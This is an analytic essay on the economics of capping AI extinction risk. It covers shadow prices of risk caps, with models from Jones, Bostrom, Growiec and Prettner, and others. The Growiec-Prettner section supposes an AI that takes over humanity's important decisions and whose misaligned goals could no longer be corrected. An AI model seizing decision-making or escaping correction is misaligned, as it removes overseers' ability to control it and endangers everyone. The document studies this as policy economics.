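The VSL can't be applied unchanged to risks this large, partly because people's wealth is limited. As Finkel and Johnson note, buying a large cut in risk leaves people poorer, so they will pay less for each further unit of safety. A VSL of $10 million implies that a person would pay $1 million to remove a 10% risk of death, which is more than most people have. Multiplying the VSL by the population leaves out this effect, which Jones's model includes by making each dollar more valuable as consumption falls.

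Extinction may also be better or worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier notes that Jones has to assume they are equally bad. Many people would call extinction worse because it prevents future lives. But some philosophers doubt that extinction is bad at all, and the asteroid budget gives no evidence that governments pay extra to prevent it.

Chevalier offers two other explanations for that budget. Voters may find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely disaster. This would be even harder for AI, where the probability is a matter of opinion. Countries can also free ride. When people stayed home during the COVID-19 pandemic, they received much of the benefit themselves, but a country that prevents extinction protects everyone and receives only a small share of the benefit. If either explanation is right, low spending is weak evidence of how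 bad people think extinction would be.

The same caution applies to Jones's comparison with COVID-19. He notes that the US gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the population. Dividing the lost GDP by the number of deaths gives about $1.1 million per death. But those people died despite the response, so their number doesn't measure how many deaths the response prevented. Jones also says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

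### Lashkari's objections

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper as "admirably bold" but questioned almost every part of its framework. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he first questions the paper's treatment of the catastrophe.

COVID-19 caused identifiable deaths, and the cost of responding was fairly clear. With AI, both the disaster and the remedy are more speculative. Some AI catastrophes, such as mass unemployment, an extreme concentration of power or the loss of meaningful work, might not kill anyone. The value of a statistical life (VSL) can't be used to price these losses, so a cap that covered them would need some other measure.

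Lashkari also doubts the probabilities. People who forecast rare disasters tend to be overconfident, and how a survey frames its questions can change their answers. He quotes critics who object that the survey behind many of these estimates came from people already worried about existential risk. These doubts matter for a cap because halving the estimated baseline risk from 1% to 0.5% turns a 0.6% cap from a demanding rule into one that changes nothing.

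Another objection is that Jones's model applies the expected-value rule to a known probability of extinction, but people who don't know the odds may prefer to prepare for the worst plausible case. If the baseline risk could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, someone who plans for the worst case would act on 2%. In Jones's original model, they would spend 23.2% of GDP, compared with 15.8% at a risk of 1%. An observer who assumed they were acting on 1% would mistake this caution about the odds for a higher value of life.

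The model also has people choose their spending once, before they learn anything. Lashkari suggests that the decision to adopt AI and the evidence about its dangers will develop together. A country could then start with moderate spending and increase it if the evidence became more worrying, so the price of a cap would change over time, as it did when a safety test uncovered a flaw.

Of his objections, the most damaging to this use of the model is that safety spending and AI development may not be separate choices. Most of the risk-reduction proposals he looked at would also affect how AI develops. Jones's own slides list slowing AI development as a possible way to reduce the risk. A slower pace might require little public money, but people would wait longer for new medicines and higher incomes, and the 15.8% does not include that loss.

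## Pricing a cap by the benefits of AI it gives up

If a cap is so strict that no amount of safety work can meet it, the only way to comply is to go without the AI. The price of the cap then depends on what the AI would have brought. The simplest version of this choice has two options, launching advanced AI now or never launching it. (Waiting for a safer launch is a third option, and it makes a big difference.)

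### The launch-or-never formula

Let U be the value of a successful launch per living person, and S the value of continuing without advanced AI. The launch has a chance p of causing immediate extinction, which counts as zero further life. With a penalty of λ on extinction, launching is worth

(1 − p)U − pλ,

and not launching is worth S. Under a cap of p*, people launch if p is below p* and refuse if it is above. A penalty leads to the same rule if the two options tie exactly at the cap:

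(1 − p*)U − p*λ = S, so λ = [(1 − p*)U − S] / p*.

If this comes out negative, the cap doesn't bind and λ is zero.

Adding U to both sides gives an even simpler result:

λ + U = (U − S) / p*.

The objective already counts extinction as a loss of U compared with a successful launch, so the total implied loss is λ + U. This total equals the forgone benefit, U − S, divided by the cap.

### Bostrom's figures

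The philosopher Nick Bostrom provides values for U and S in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts years of life and considers only people alive now. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he sets S at 40 years. For U, he assumes that superintelligent AI would develop medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

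With no extra penalty, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes, so refusing the operation isn't safe either.

The paper labels its tables of break-even risks "acceptable AI-risk". But Bostrom has since told a critic online that the model is meant to show only that, under his assumptions, launching at any risk below 97% would increase life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". The model leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed and the possibility that people care less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth.

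The break-even risk also depends on how much AI improves medicine. If people lived another 60 years instead of 1,400, it would fall to 33%. If those years were also twice as good as years now, it would be 67%.

The table shows what different caps imply with Bostrom's original figures.

| Cap | Shadow price, in life-years per person | Shadow price divided by U |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 12,200 | 9 |
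| 1% | about 135,000 | 96 |
| One in a million | about 1.4 billion | about 970,000 |
| One in 100 million | about 140 billion | about 97 million |

A VSL of $10 million, spread over 40 years, is $250,000 per year of life. At that value, the shadow price of a 1% cap is about $34 billion per person. Like the VSL, this is a rate, not a sum anyone could pay.

A single refusal sets only a lower limit on the penalty, as it did for the company with two projects. If a government with a 1% cap turns down a launch with a 10% risk, that limit is 12,200 life-years. The penalty has to be 135,000 life-years only if the government would also turn down a launch with a risk just over 1%.

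### Deaths and extinction

The critic who questioned Bostrom's 97% pointed to a footnote in the paper, according to which the probability of doom can be read more generally as the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. The critic thinks that most people would find the certain death of 97% horrible, and that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

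Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. He added that the second deal leaves people with extremely unequal outcomes, and some people care about inequality in itself.

The critic is right that the model puts no value on humanity continuing. Anyone who values it has a reason to add a penalty for extinction, but the comparison doesn't show whether that penalty should be 100 life-years per person or 100 billion.

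### Why bigger stakes may not help

It's tempting to defend a high price by saying that the stakes are astronomical. Extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, so surely a huge penalty is appropriate. The trouble is that a successful launch would allow many of those lives, so they belong in U as well. Dividing the formula by U gives

λ/U = (1 − p*)/p* − S/(p*U).

As U grows with S fixed, the last term shrinks toward zero and λ/U approaches (1 − p*)/p*. For a 1% cap, this limit is 99, and the ratio is 96 when U is 1,400 years and 98.7 when U is 14,000 years. The shadow price therefore grows along with the benefits, so larger benefits never make the cap easier to justify.

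The total implied loss also rises as the cap tightens, but without limit, because it is always 1/p* times the forgone benefit. A 1% cap implies that extinction is 100 times worse than forgoing everything AI would add, and a cap of one in 100 million implies that it is 100 million times worse.

Future lives do help to justify a cap if they would exist with or without AI. Suppose humanity has a long future worth F life-years per living person, which only extinction would take away. F then belongs in both U and S, and the shadow price becomes

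[(1 − p*)(U + F) − (S + F)] / p* = λ − F.

Each life-year of this shared future replaces one life-year of the penalty. With Bostrom's figures, a 1% cap needs no extra penalty if F is about 135,000, or roughly 1,700 future lives of 80 years for each person now alive. For a cap of one in 100 million to need no extra penalty, there must be about 1.7 billion such lives per person.

A defender of the cap therefore has to argue that humanity can have nearly as good a future without advanced AI. To justify a 1% cap with no extra penalty, S must be at least 99% of U. That is hard to believe if people need AI to cure aging or avoid other catastrophes, but much easier if they would make the same progress more slowly without it.

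### How much more is a longer life worth?

In Bostrom's simple model, 1,400 years of life are 35 times as good as 40. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, which suggests that extra years are worth less to people who already expect many.

In an appendix, Bostrom represents this by raising the number of years to a power below one. He takes a typical value from health economics, 0.74. If we apply this to the choice between launching now and never, the break-even risk is

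1 − (40/1,400)^0.74 ≈ 93%.

This is barely lower than 97%. Discounting future years has a larger effect. At 3% a year, with no other adjustment, 40 years of life expectancy are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth only about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44%.

A 1% cap is still far stricter. To agree with it without adding a penalty, a person would have to consider 1,400 years of life only about 1% better than 40. Hardly anyone values a longer life in good health that little, though many people might see getting richer that way.

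### Diminishing returns to wealth

Charles Jones, whose model of safety spending put a price on caps in dollars, had earlier asked in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) how much risk people should accept for faster economic growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/c^γ, where c is consumption. At γ = 1, which gives logarithmic utility, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar half as much. At γ = 2 they value it a quarter as much, and at γ = 3 an eighth.

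The working-paper version, Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), starts with a model in which society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. People should keep going until

v(c) = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At $250,000 per year of life and average US consumption of about $40,000, v is about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, people should stop when v reaches 10.

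Under logarithmic utility, v takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people are 55 times richer and have accepted a total risk of 33%. At γ = 2, v reaches 10 after only 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the benefit-to-risk ratio is 5. This is below v's starting value of 6, so people shouldn't turn the AI on at all, even under logarithmic utility.

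Jones then considers a choice much closer to launch-or-never, in which AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but its launch brings a one-time risk of extinction. The highest risk worth taking is 35% at a γ just above 1, 4.9% at γ = 2 and 1.9% at γ = 3. In July 2025 slides summarizing the published paper, Jones gives 33% for logarithmic utility and 2% or less for a γ of 2 or 3. A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* noticed that these cutoffs are roughly what Aaronson calls a Faust parameter.

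The case of γ = 2 shows why the cutoff falls so much. On a scale where a year of life at today's average US consumption is worth 6, even an infinitely rich year is worth only 7. The model discounts future years by 2% a year after allowing for deaths and births, so an endless run of perfect years is worth 7/0.02 = 350. Ordinary growth already brings people closer to the maximum over time, which makes the future without AI worth

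S = 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325.

With 10% growth, people get there sooner:

U = 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7.

The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or about 4.9%. People in this model risk losing 325 to gain less than 17.

The next table puts these values into the launch-or-never formula. Bostrom and Jones measure value in different units, so the table gives each shadow price as a multiple of S, the value of the whole future without AI.

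| Model | Break-even risk | Price of a 1% cap | Price of a one-in-a-million cap | Price of a one-in-100-million cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1,400 years | 97% | 3,365 | 34 million | 3.4 billion |
| Jones, near-logarithmic utility | 35% | 52 | 540,000 | 54 million |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 4.1 | 51,000 | 5.1 million |
| Jones, γ = 3 | 1.9% | 0.9 | 19,000 | 1.9 million |

At γ = 3, supporters of a 1% cap need only believe that extinction is about twice as bad as the model assumes, perhaps because it would end humanity as well as kill everyone alive.

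Diminishing returns shrink the benefit that people give up, but the formula still divides that benefit by p*, so a very strict cap can still imply a very large penalty. At γ = 3, a cap of one in 100 million implies a penalty 1.9 million times the value of the entire future without AI. Diminishing returns alone would justify that cap only if γ were in the thousands.

### Rich and poor

Jones's cutoffs use the average consumption of Americans, who are rich by world standards. Poorer people have more to gain from growth and, in this model, less to lose. With γ at 2, halving the starting level of consumption raises the break-even risk from 4.9% to 10%, and doubling it lowers the break-even risk to 2.4%.

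A 1% cap therefore implies a penalty of 10 times S for the poorer person and only 1.4 times S for the richer one. A cap that seems like common sense to a wealthy country may look expensive to a poor one. (This assumes that everyone's income would grow at the same rate, which is far from certain.)

### Infinite growth

Some people expect AI to lead to a singularity, which in economic models means infinite consumption. Under logarithmic utility, infinite consumption has infinite value, so people should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

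With γ above 1, utility can never exceed some maximum. At γ = 2, replacing 10% growth with an immediate singularity raises U only from 341.7 to 350, and the cutoff from 4.9% to 7.1%. At γ = 3, the cutoff rises from 1.9% to 2.6%. Stanford GSB Insights' *What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024) quotes Jones as saying that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity" because everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates. He is exaggerating a little, since 10% growth brings two thirds of the utility gain from a singularity in the γ = 2 example.

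A 1% cap would thus imply a price of 6.6 times S even if AI made everyone infinitely rich. Bounded utility keeps this price from rising without limit as the promised wealth grows.

But the bound applies to how good one person's year can be. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* doubts that wealth would have diminishing returns for digital people who can copy and modify themselves. If wealth also created more lives, and those lives counted, total value could keep growing after each person's year was as good as it could be. Jones's results don't cover this possibility.

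### When AI also lowers mortality

Longer lives also get around the bound. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. At γ = 2, the discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the value of a successful launch becomes

U = 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) ≈ 458.

The break-even risk rises from 4.9% to 29%, and at γ = 3 it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Jones explains the increase by noting that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk. A person who would otherwise have died of cancer can die from AI instead, and in this model only their total chance of dying matters.

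This restores much of the penalty that diminishing returns had removed. A 1% cap now implies a penalty of about 40 times S at γ = 2 and 35 times S at γ = 3. The penalty therefore depends less on how rich AI would make people than on whether it would keep them alive. Bostrom's break-even risk is so high because the only benefit he counts is longer life.

Like Jones's later model, this one treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that people who reject this equivalence, as Bostrom's critic does, could justify lower cutoffs.

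### Giving the future more weight

A lower discount rate gives future generations more weight. If AI doesn't affect mortality, this makes people more cautious, because both U and S grow while the gap between them stays limited. In the γ = 2 example, cutting the discount rate from 2% to 0.1% raises S to about 6,952 and U to about 6,990. The break-even risk falls to 0.54%, so a 1% cap no longer binds and has no shadow price.

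In this case, the shared future exists with or without AI. As the discount rate approaches zero, the gap between U and S approaches 40. The discount rate would have to be about 0.00000018% a year for the break-even risk to match Russell's one in 100 million. That is like expecting humanity to last more than 500 million years without AI and counting every year equally. If the discount rate instead equals a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the break-even risk is about one in 175,000, still hundreds of times higher than Russell's number.

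If AI also reduces mortality, giving the future more weight has the opposite effect. Jones considers a singularity that halves the death rate, with a discount rate low enough that the future is discounted by only 0.05% a year with AI and 0.55% without it. At γ = 2, the break-even risk is 91%, compared with the 3% it would be without the fall in mortality.

Part of this comes from assuming that people keep having children at the same rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones therefore gives a second example in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. With no discounting, people should accept a risk of up to 50% to double lifespans in this way. This is less extreme, but it still relies on counting a larger population as better, which many people reject.

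### When a planner would decline to build AI

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions with a similar model. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to develop transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable job better than people. They assume the AI would take over the world's important decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold back growth. The economy could grow by 30% a year instead of 1.75% if the AI's goals matched human welfare, but everyone would die if they didn't.

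In their main case, risk aversion is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3% a year. The planner would decline to build AI if:

- the AI would cause immediate extinction with a probability above 0.28% (one passage in the paper says 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion both give 0.28%);
- extinction was certain and would come less than 196 years after the takeover;
- there was a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction and more than a 1.2% chance of extinction 50 years later, for instance because the AI's goals could no longer be corrected;
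- the yearly risk of extinction kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, however slightly.

The first three results are closely related. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after 196 years makes up about 0.28% of the total value of the future, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. Everything after 50 years makes up about 22%, so the planner accepts a larger chance of a disaster then than of one now.

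With a cutoff of 0.28%, the planner would already refuse any launch that a 1% cap forbids, so that cap has a shadow price of zero. A cap of one in a million would have a shadow price of about 2,800 times S, and a cap of one in 100 million about 280,000 times S.

The cutoff depends heavily on risk aversion. With 30% growth and the same discount rate, it is 45% for logarithmic utility and about 0.001% for a risk aversion of 2. At a risk aversion of 0.7, the planner would build AI at any risk short of certain extinction.

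Jones gets a cutoff of 4.9% at a risk aversion of 2, while Growiec and Prettner get one thousands of times smaller, even though they assume faster growth. The difference comes from how much they assume life is worth today. In Growiec and Prettner's model, life has no value when consumption is at a minimum subsistence level. Their cutoffs imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times this level, so if people now consume about $47,000 a year, a person could subsist on $1 a year.

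The starting point is so high that, at a risk aversion of 1.5, life today is already 99.5% as good as it could ever be, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones uses 6 years of consumption, based on the value of a statistical life (VSL). Changing only this value to 6 in Growiec and Prettner's model raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. A 1% cap would then bind, at a price of about 18 times S.

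The 0.28% figure is weak support for a strict cap because it comes from a very high value of life that Growiec and Prettner don't estimate from people's choices. Anyone who accepts that value has in effect already accepted most of the shadow price the cap implies, before adding a penalty.

Even if the planner's view is right, a cap could change what happens. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to launch, and that these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks. If they have logarithmic utility, they would accept a 45% chance of extinction in the same model. A 1% cap would stop them from taking that risk, and the planner would lose nothing under it.

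## When the cap delays AI instead of forbidding it

Many supporters of a cap want to delay advanced AI until it is safe enough, not give it up forever. If safety research keeps lowering the risk of a launch, people can launch once the risk falls to p*. Their loss from the delay may be much smaller than their loss from going without AI.

### The last year of waiting

Loosening the cap slightly would let people launch AI slightly sooner, so the shadow price depends on the end of the wait. The total loss from a catastrophe that the cap implies equals what people lose by waiting through the last year, divided by the risk removed in that year.

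Let m be a person's chance of dying in a year. Someone who dies during a one-year delay misses the long life after the launch, worth U life-years. Everyone else gets about one extra year of ordinary life before the launch. On average, each person therefore loses about mU − 1 life-years from the delay. With constant mortality, S is 1/m, so this loss equals m(U − S).

The same year lowers the launch risk by about r × p*. At the cap, the two sides have to balance:

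r × p* × (λ + U) = m(U − S), so λ + U = (m/r) × (U − S)/p*.

This is the launch-or-never total multiplied by m/r. When U is much larger than S, it is roughly (m/r) × U/p*.

Take Bostrom's figures of 1,400 years with AI and 40 without, which correspond to a yearly mortality of 2.5%. Suppose the launch risk falls at a rate of 20% a year and the cap is 0.1%. Then:

- a year's delay costs 0.025 × 1,400 − 1 = 34 life-years per person;
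- it removes 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 of launch risk;
- the total implied loss is 34 / 0.0002 = 170,000 life-years per person.

The launch-or-never figure for the same cap is 1.36 million, eight times as much. For Russell's cap of one in 100 million, the total falls from 136 billion life-years to 17 billion.

The calculation assumes a constant population, in which births replace deaths, so extinction would kill as many people at the end of the wait as at the start. If we count extinction only as a loss to people alive today, the total drops to about 151,000, because fewer of them remain alive each year and their expected losses from a launch fall at a rate of m + r instead of r.

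The whole wait can still greatly reduce life expectancy, even though the shadow price is lower at the margin. If the launch risk starts at 10%, it takes 23 years to fall to 0.1%, and about 44% of the people alive today would die before then. People alive today would have a life expectancy of 1,260 years if AI were launched immediately, about 800 if the launch were delayed until the risk met the cap, and 40 if AI were never launched.

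The 2.5% is also too high for today's world. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 0.76% of the population each year. At that rate, a year's delay means losing 9.6 life-years per person, and the total implied loss is about 48,000. The death rate will probably rise as the population ages, so the true figure for a long wait is between the two.

The loss from waiting also varies from person to person. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year loses an average of 139 life-years from a year's delay. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing, because their mortality is already as low as it would be after a successful launch. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young, the healthy and the better off. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to treat delay as a greater loss.

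### When safety progress is slow

The saving depends on safety improving faster than people die. The table keeps the cap at 0.1% and changes only the rate of progress.

| Rate at which launch risk falls | Wait from 10% risk to 0.1% | Total implied loss, in life-years per person | Compared with launch-or-never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 9 years | 68,000 | One twentieth |
| 20% a year | 23 years | 170,000 | One eighth |
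| 10% a year | 46 years | 340,000 | One quarter |
| 2.5% a year | 184 years | 1.36 million | The same |
| 1% a year | 461 years | 3.4 million | 2.5 times |
| 0.1% a year | 4,605 years | 34 million | 25 times |

A delay can have a higher shadow price than a permanent ban. The launch-or-never figure includes the long lives that one population would miss, while the constant-population calculation for a 461-year wait includes those missed by every generation that dies during the wait. For people alive today, a wait that long is no different from a permanent ban. If only their losses count, the shadow price of a delay never exceeds the launch-or-never figure.

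Progress is unlikely to be steady, though. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once a full system exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the launch risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

Under this schedule, the risk falls from 10% to about 5.2% after 16 months and 4.0% after a little over six years. With the same lifespans and mortality as before, a cap of 6% implies a total loss of about 2,000 life-years per person, not much more than the 1,400 already included in the objective. A cap of 5% implies about 13,000. The difference is so large because the risk reaches 6% while safety is improving quickly, but reaches 5% only after progress has slowed.

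A cap of 0.1% would take 189 years to reach and imply a shadow price of about 1.7 million life-years, more than the launch-or-never figure. So a strict cap can be defended as a mere delay only if safety research keeps making progress long after researchers have solved the easy problems.

### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom also asks when people should launch if no cap applies and extinction carries no extra penalty. If the risk is p₀ today, launching after t years gives people now alive an average of

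E(t) = S(1 − e^(−mt)) + e^(−mt)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))U

further years of life. The first term is the ordinary life they get before the launch. The second is the long life afterward, multiplied by their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

Setting the slope of E(t) to zero shows that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m − m₁)/(m + r),

where m₁ is the yearly mortality after a successful launch, one in 1,400. If the risk is already lower than this, they should launch at once. The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times, along with the launch risk that this formula implies. The rates of progress here are the fraction of the risk that a full year removes.

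| Risk removed each year | Best wait from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 95% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | 17 years | 93% |
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |
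| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31. That looks like a misprint, since his formula gives 31.)

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, people don't need to wait long. If it is very slow, most of them would die before the wait achieved much.

The last column shows which caps have no shadow price. When safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, people who care only about their life expectancy would launch at a risk of 19%, so a cap of 19% or looser doesn't constrain them. Even if research removed 99% of the risk each year, they would launch at a risk of 0.5%, so a cap of 0.1% would still bind.

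Discounting and quality of life change the waiting times a good deal. This table starts from a 50% risk.

| Assumptions | Best wait if 1% of the risk goes each year | If 10% goes | If 50% goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounted, and life after AI is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
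| Discounted, and life after AI is ten times as good | None | 4.1 years | 2.8 years |
| Discounted, twice as good, with diminishing value of extra life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting favors waiting because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life much more than the value of the next few decades. A better life after AI favors launching sooner, but only up to a point, because a failed launch would deprive people of that life too. Once life after AI is good enough, the best launch date depends only on the chance of living to enjoy it. With 10% progress, people should still wait about 3.6 years even if that life were infinitely good.

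In the version with all three adjustments, Bostrom reports a launch risk of about 21% when research removes 10% of a high initial risk each year, and about 4% when it removes 50% each year. Both are far above the caps that people like Russell have in mind.

Strict caps would lead to fewer deaths during the wait if doctors could slow aging without advanced AI. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch at less risk to their lives than ten years of waiting carries today. If mortality fell to one in 1,400 a year, a delay would lose no life-years, and the cap's shadow price in this model would be zero.

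Mortality could also rise. Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of superintelligence might help people build bioweapons or set off a major war, and he considers a sudden rise more likely than a sudden fall. One of his scenarios has a windfall followed by slower progress, with the full system already available and an initial risk of 20%. In that scenario, doubling the mortality rate shortens the best pause from 16 months to under seven.

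Another version of the model includes safety tests, which dangerous systems are more likely to fail. People don't know at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between, and they decide whether to launch as results come in. In one scenario, testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off with testing because they get the benefits sooner. A 16% cap on the overall risk would forbid this better plan and allow the one without tests. The case is similar to that of the developer who had a reason not to test for a flaw.

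### Häggström's criticism

All these waiting times count only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this abhorrent as a guide to AI policy because he cares about future generations. Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that future generations matter enormously. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but mostly as concern for living relatives and friends.

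Bostrom says he leaves future generations for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion after politicians and AI executives had acted on it. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody launches superintelligent AI.

Bostrom has answered similar complaints from online commenters. He sees counting only existing people as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies separately. He doesn't argue that it is the correct view, or one he would endorse all things considered. In his view, a wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk. He adds that people's concern for their children favors a later launch, but their concern for their parents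 favors an earlier one.

That is a fair defense of studying the question, but it leaves little reason to treat the waiting times as advice. Another commenter points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, which might well have wiped out humanity long ago.

Even a little concern for the future also changes the results substantially. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. In Bostrom's model, the optimal wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%. Their life expectancy would fall from about 910 years to about 820.

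Consent is harder to include, because a penalty on extinction changes how much risk is acceptable but can't show that people have agreed to take that risk, however large the penalty is.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom made nearly the opposite case in "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper about what is lost by delaying technology. As he now summarizes it, even a very long delay can in theory be best if it lowers existential risk and future people's interests count too.

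Suppose humanity could have another billion good years. Delaying AI by a year would lose at most one billionth of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth ten million of those years.

This changes the price of a cap a lot. Suppose the population stays at its present size, so the future contains a billion life-years for each person now alive. A year's delay still costs 34 life-years per person through deaths during the wait. Adding a lost year of the long future makes 35. With the launch risk falling at 20% a year, the expected-value rule alone would tell people to keep waiting until

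0.2 × p × 1 billion = 35,

which gives a risk of about one in 6 million. A cap of 0.1% doesn't bind, and neither does a cap of one in a million. Both are looser than what people would choose anyway.

Russell's cap still binds. It implies a total loss of 35 / (0.2 × 0.00000001), or 17.5 billion life-years per person, almost the same as the earlier 17 billion, which counted only people alive today. But someone who values the long future already counts a loss of a billion life-years per person, so the implied total is only 17.5 times their own figure. For someone who counts only the 1,400 years, it is about 12 million times their figure.

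In the launch-or-never choice, a bigger future helped justify a strict cap only if humanity could have that future without AI. When the cap delays the launch instead, humanity still gets the benefits later, so the delay leaves almost all of the long future intact. Only extinction would eliminate it, so the shadow price implied by a strict cap can look quite ordinary.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* objects to giving the far future this much influence. It argues that people can reliably predict only the short-term effects of a policy, and should be very reluctant to accept massive, concrete harm to people alive today for benefits that would take billions of years to fully arrive. This is a good reason to distrust a figure like a billion life-years. But if an AI killed everyone at launch, those deaths would be a short-term effect. The uncertainty is about how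 much future value they would destroy, and a much smaller figure would still matter. At a million life-years per person, the expected-value rule would delay launch until the risk fell to about one in 6,000.

### When waiting is dangerous

The argument for patience fails if humanity might not survive the wait. Pandemics, nuclear war or an unsafe AI built by somebody else could destroy humanity's long-term future before a careful launch. If a successful launch would remove those dangers, every year of delay prolongs them.

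Let b be the yearly chance of extinction from such causes. Each year of delay then adds a loss of b × 1 billion life-years per person. The next table uses the same billion-year future and 20% rate of safety progress. Its last two columns give the total implied loss as a multiple of the loss that people already count.

| Yearly extinction risk while waiting | Launch risk at which the expected-value rule stops waiting | Cap of 0.1% | Cap of one in 100 million |
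|---|---|---|---|
| None | One in 6 million | Doesn't bind | 17.5 |
| One in a million | One in 190,000 | Doesn't bind | About 520 |
| 0.01% | One in 2,000 | Doesn't bind | About 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | About 500,000 |

Even a yearly risk b of one in a million makes a big difference. Once b is much larger than that, the size of the future hardly matters, because waiting and launching both put all of it at risk. The rule is then to wait as long as the launch risk removed by each year of waiting, r × p, is greater than b.

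*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of causing human extinction in a given year. If those were the only danger, strict caps would have fairly modest shadow prices. Human-made dangers may be far greater. An older model by the charity evaluator GiveWell uses a conference survey in which the median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI.

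Spreading the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years in GiveWell's model gives about 0.16% a year. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile only if it cut the 5% risk from AI by at least 3% of its value. Safety research that lowers the risk by 20% a year would easily justify delay at first, but not once the launch risk was down to about 0.8%. The risk estimates are guesses by conference participants, so the 0.8% only roughly illustrates how a strict cap can add more risk than it removes when other dangers are high.

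Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more general argument for faster progress. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is, so faster progress means humanity spends less time at each level, including the dangerous ones. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with an extinction risk of 0.5% a year, after which it is safe. If that takes 50 years, the chance of survival is e^(−0.25), or about 78%. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 25 years and the chance rises to about 88%.

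Stopping doesn't help in this model, because a catastrophe eventually happens if technology stays at a level where the risk is above zero. If no later level is safe enough, the catastrophe is inevitable at any speed, so faster progress can't make it more likely.

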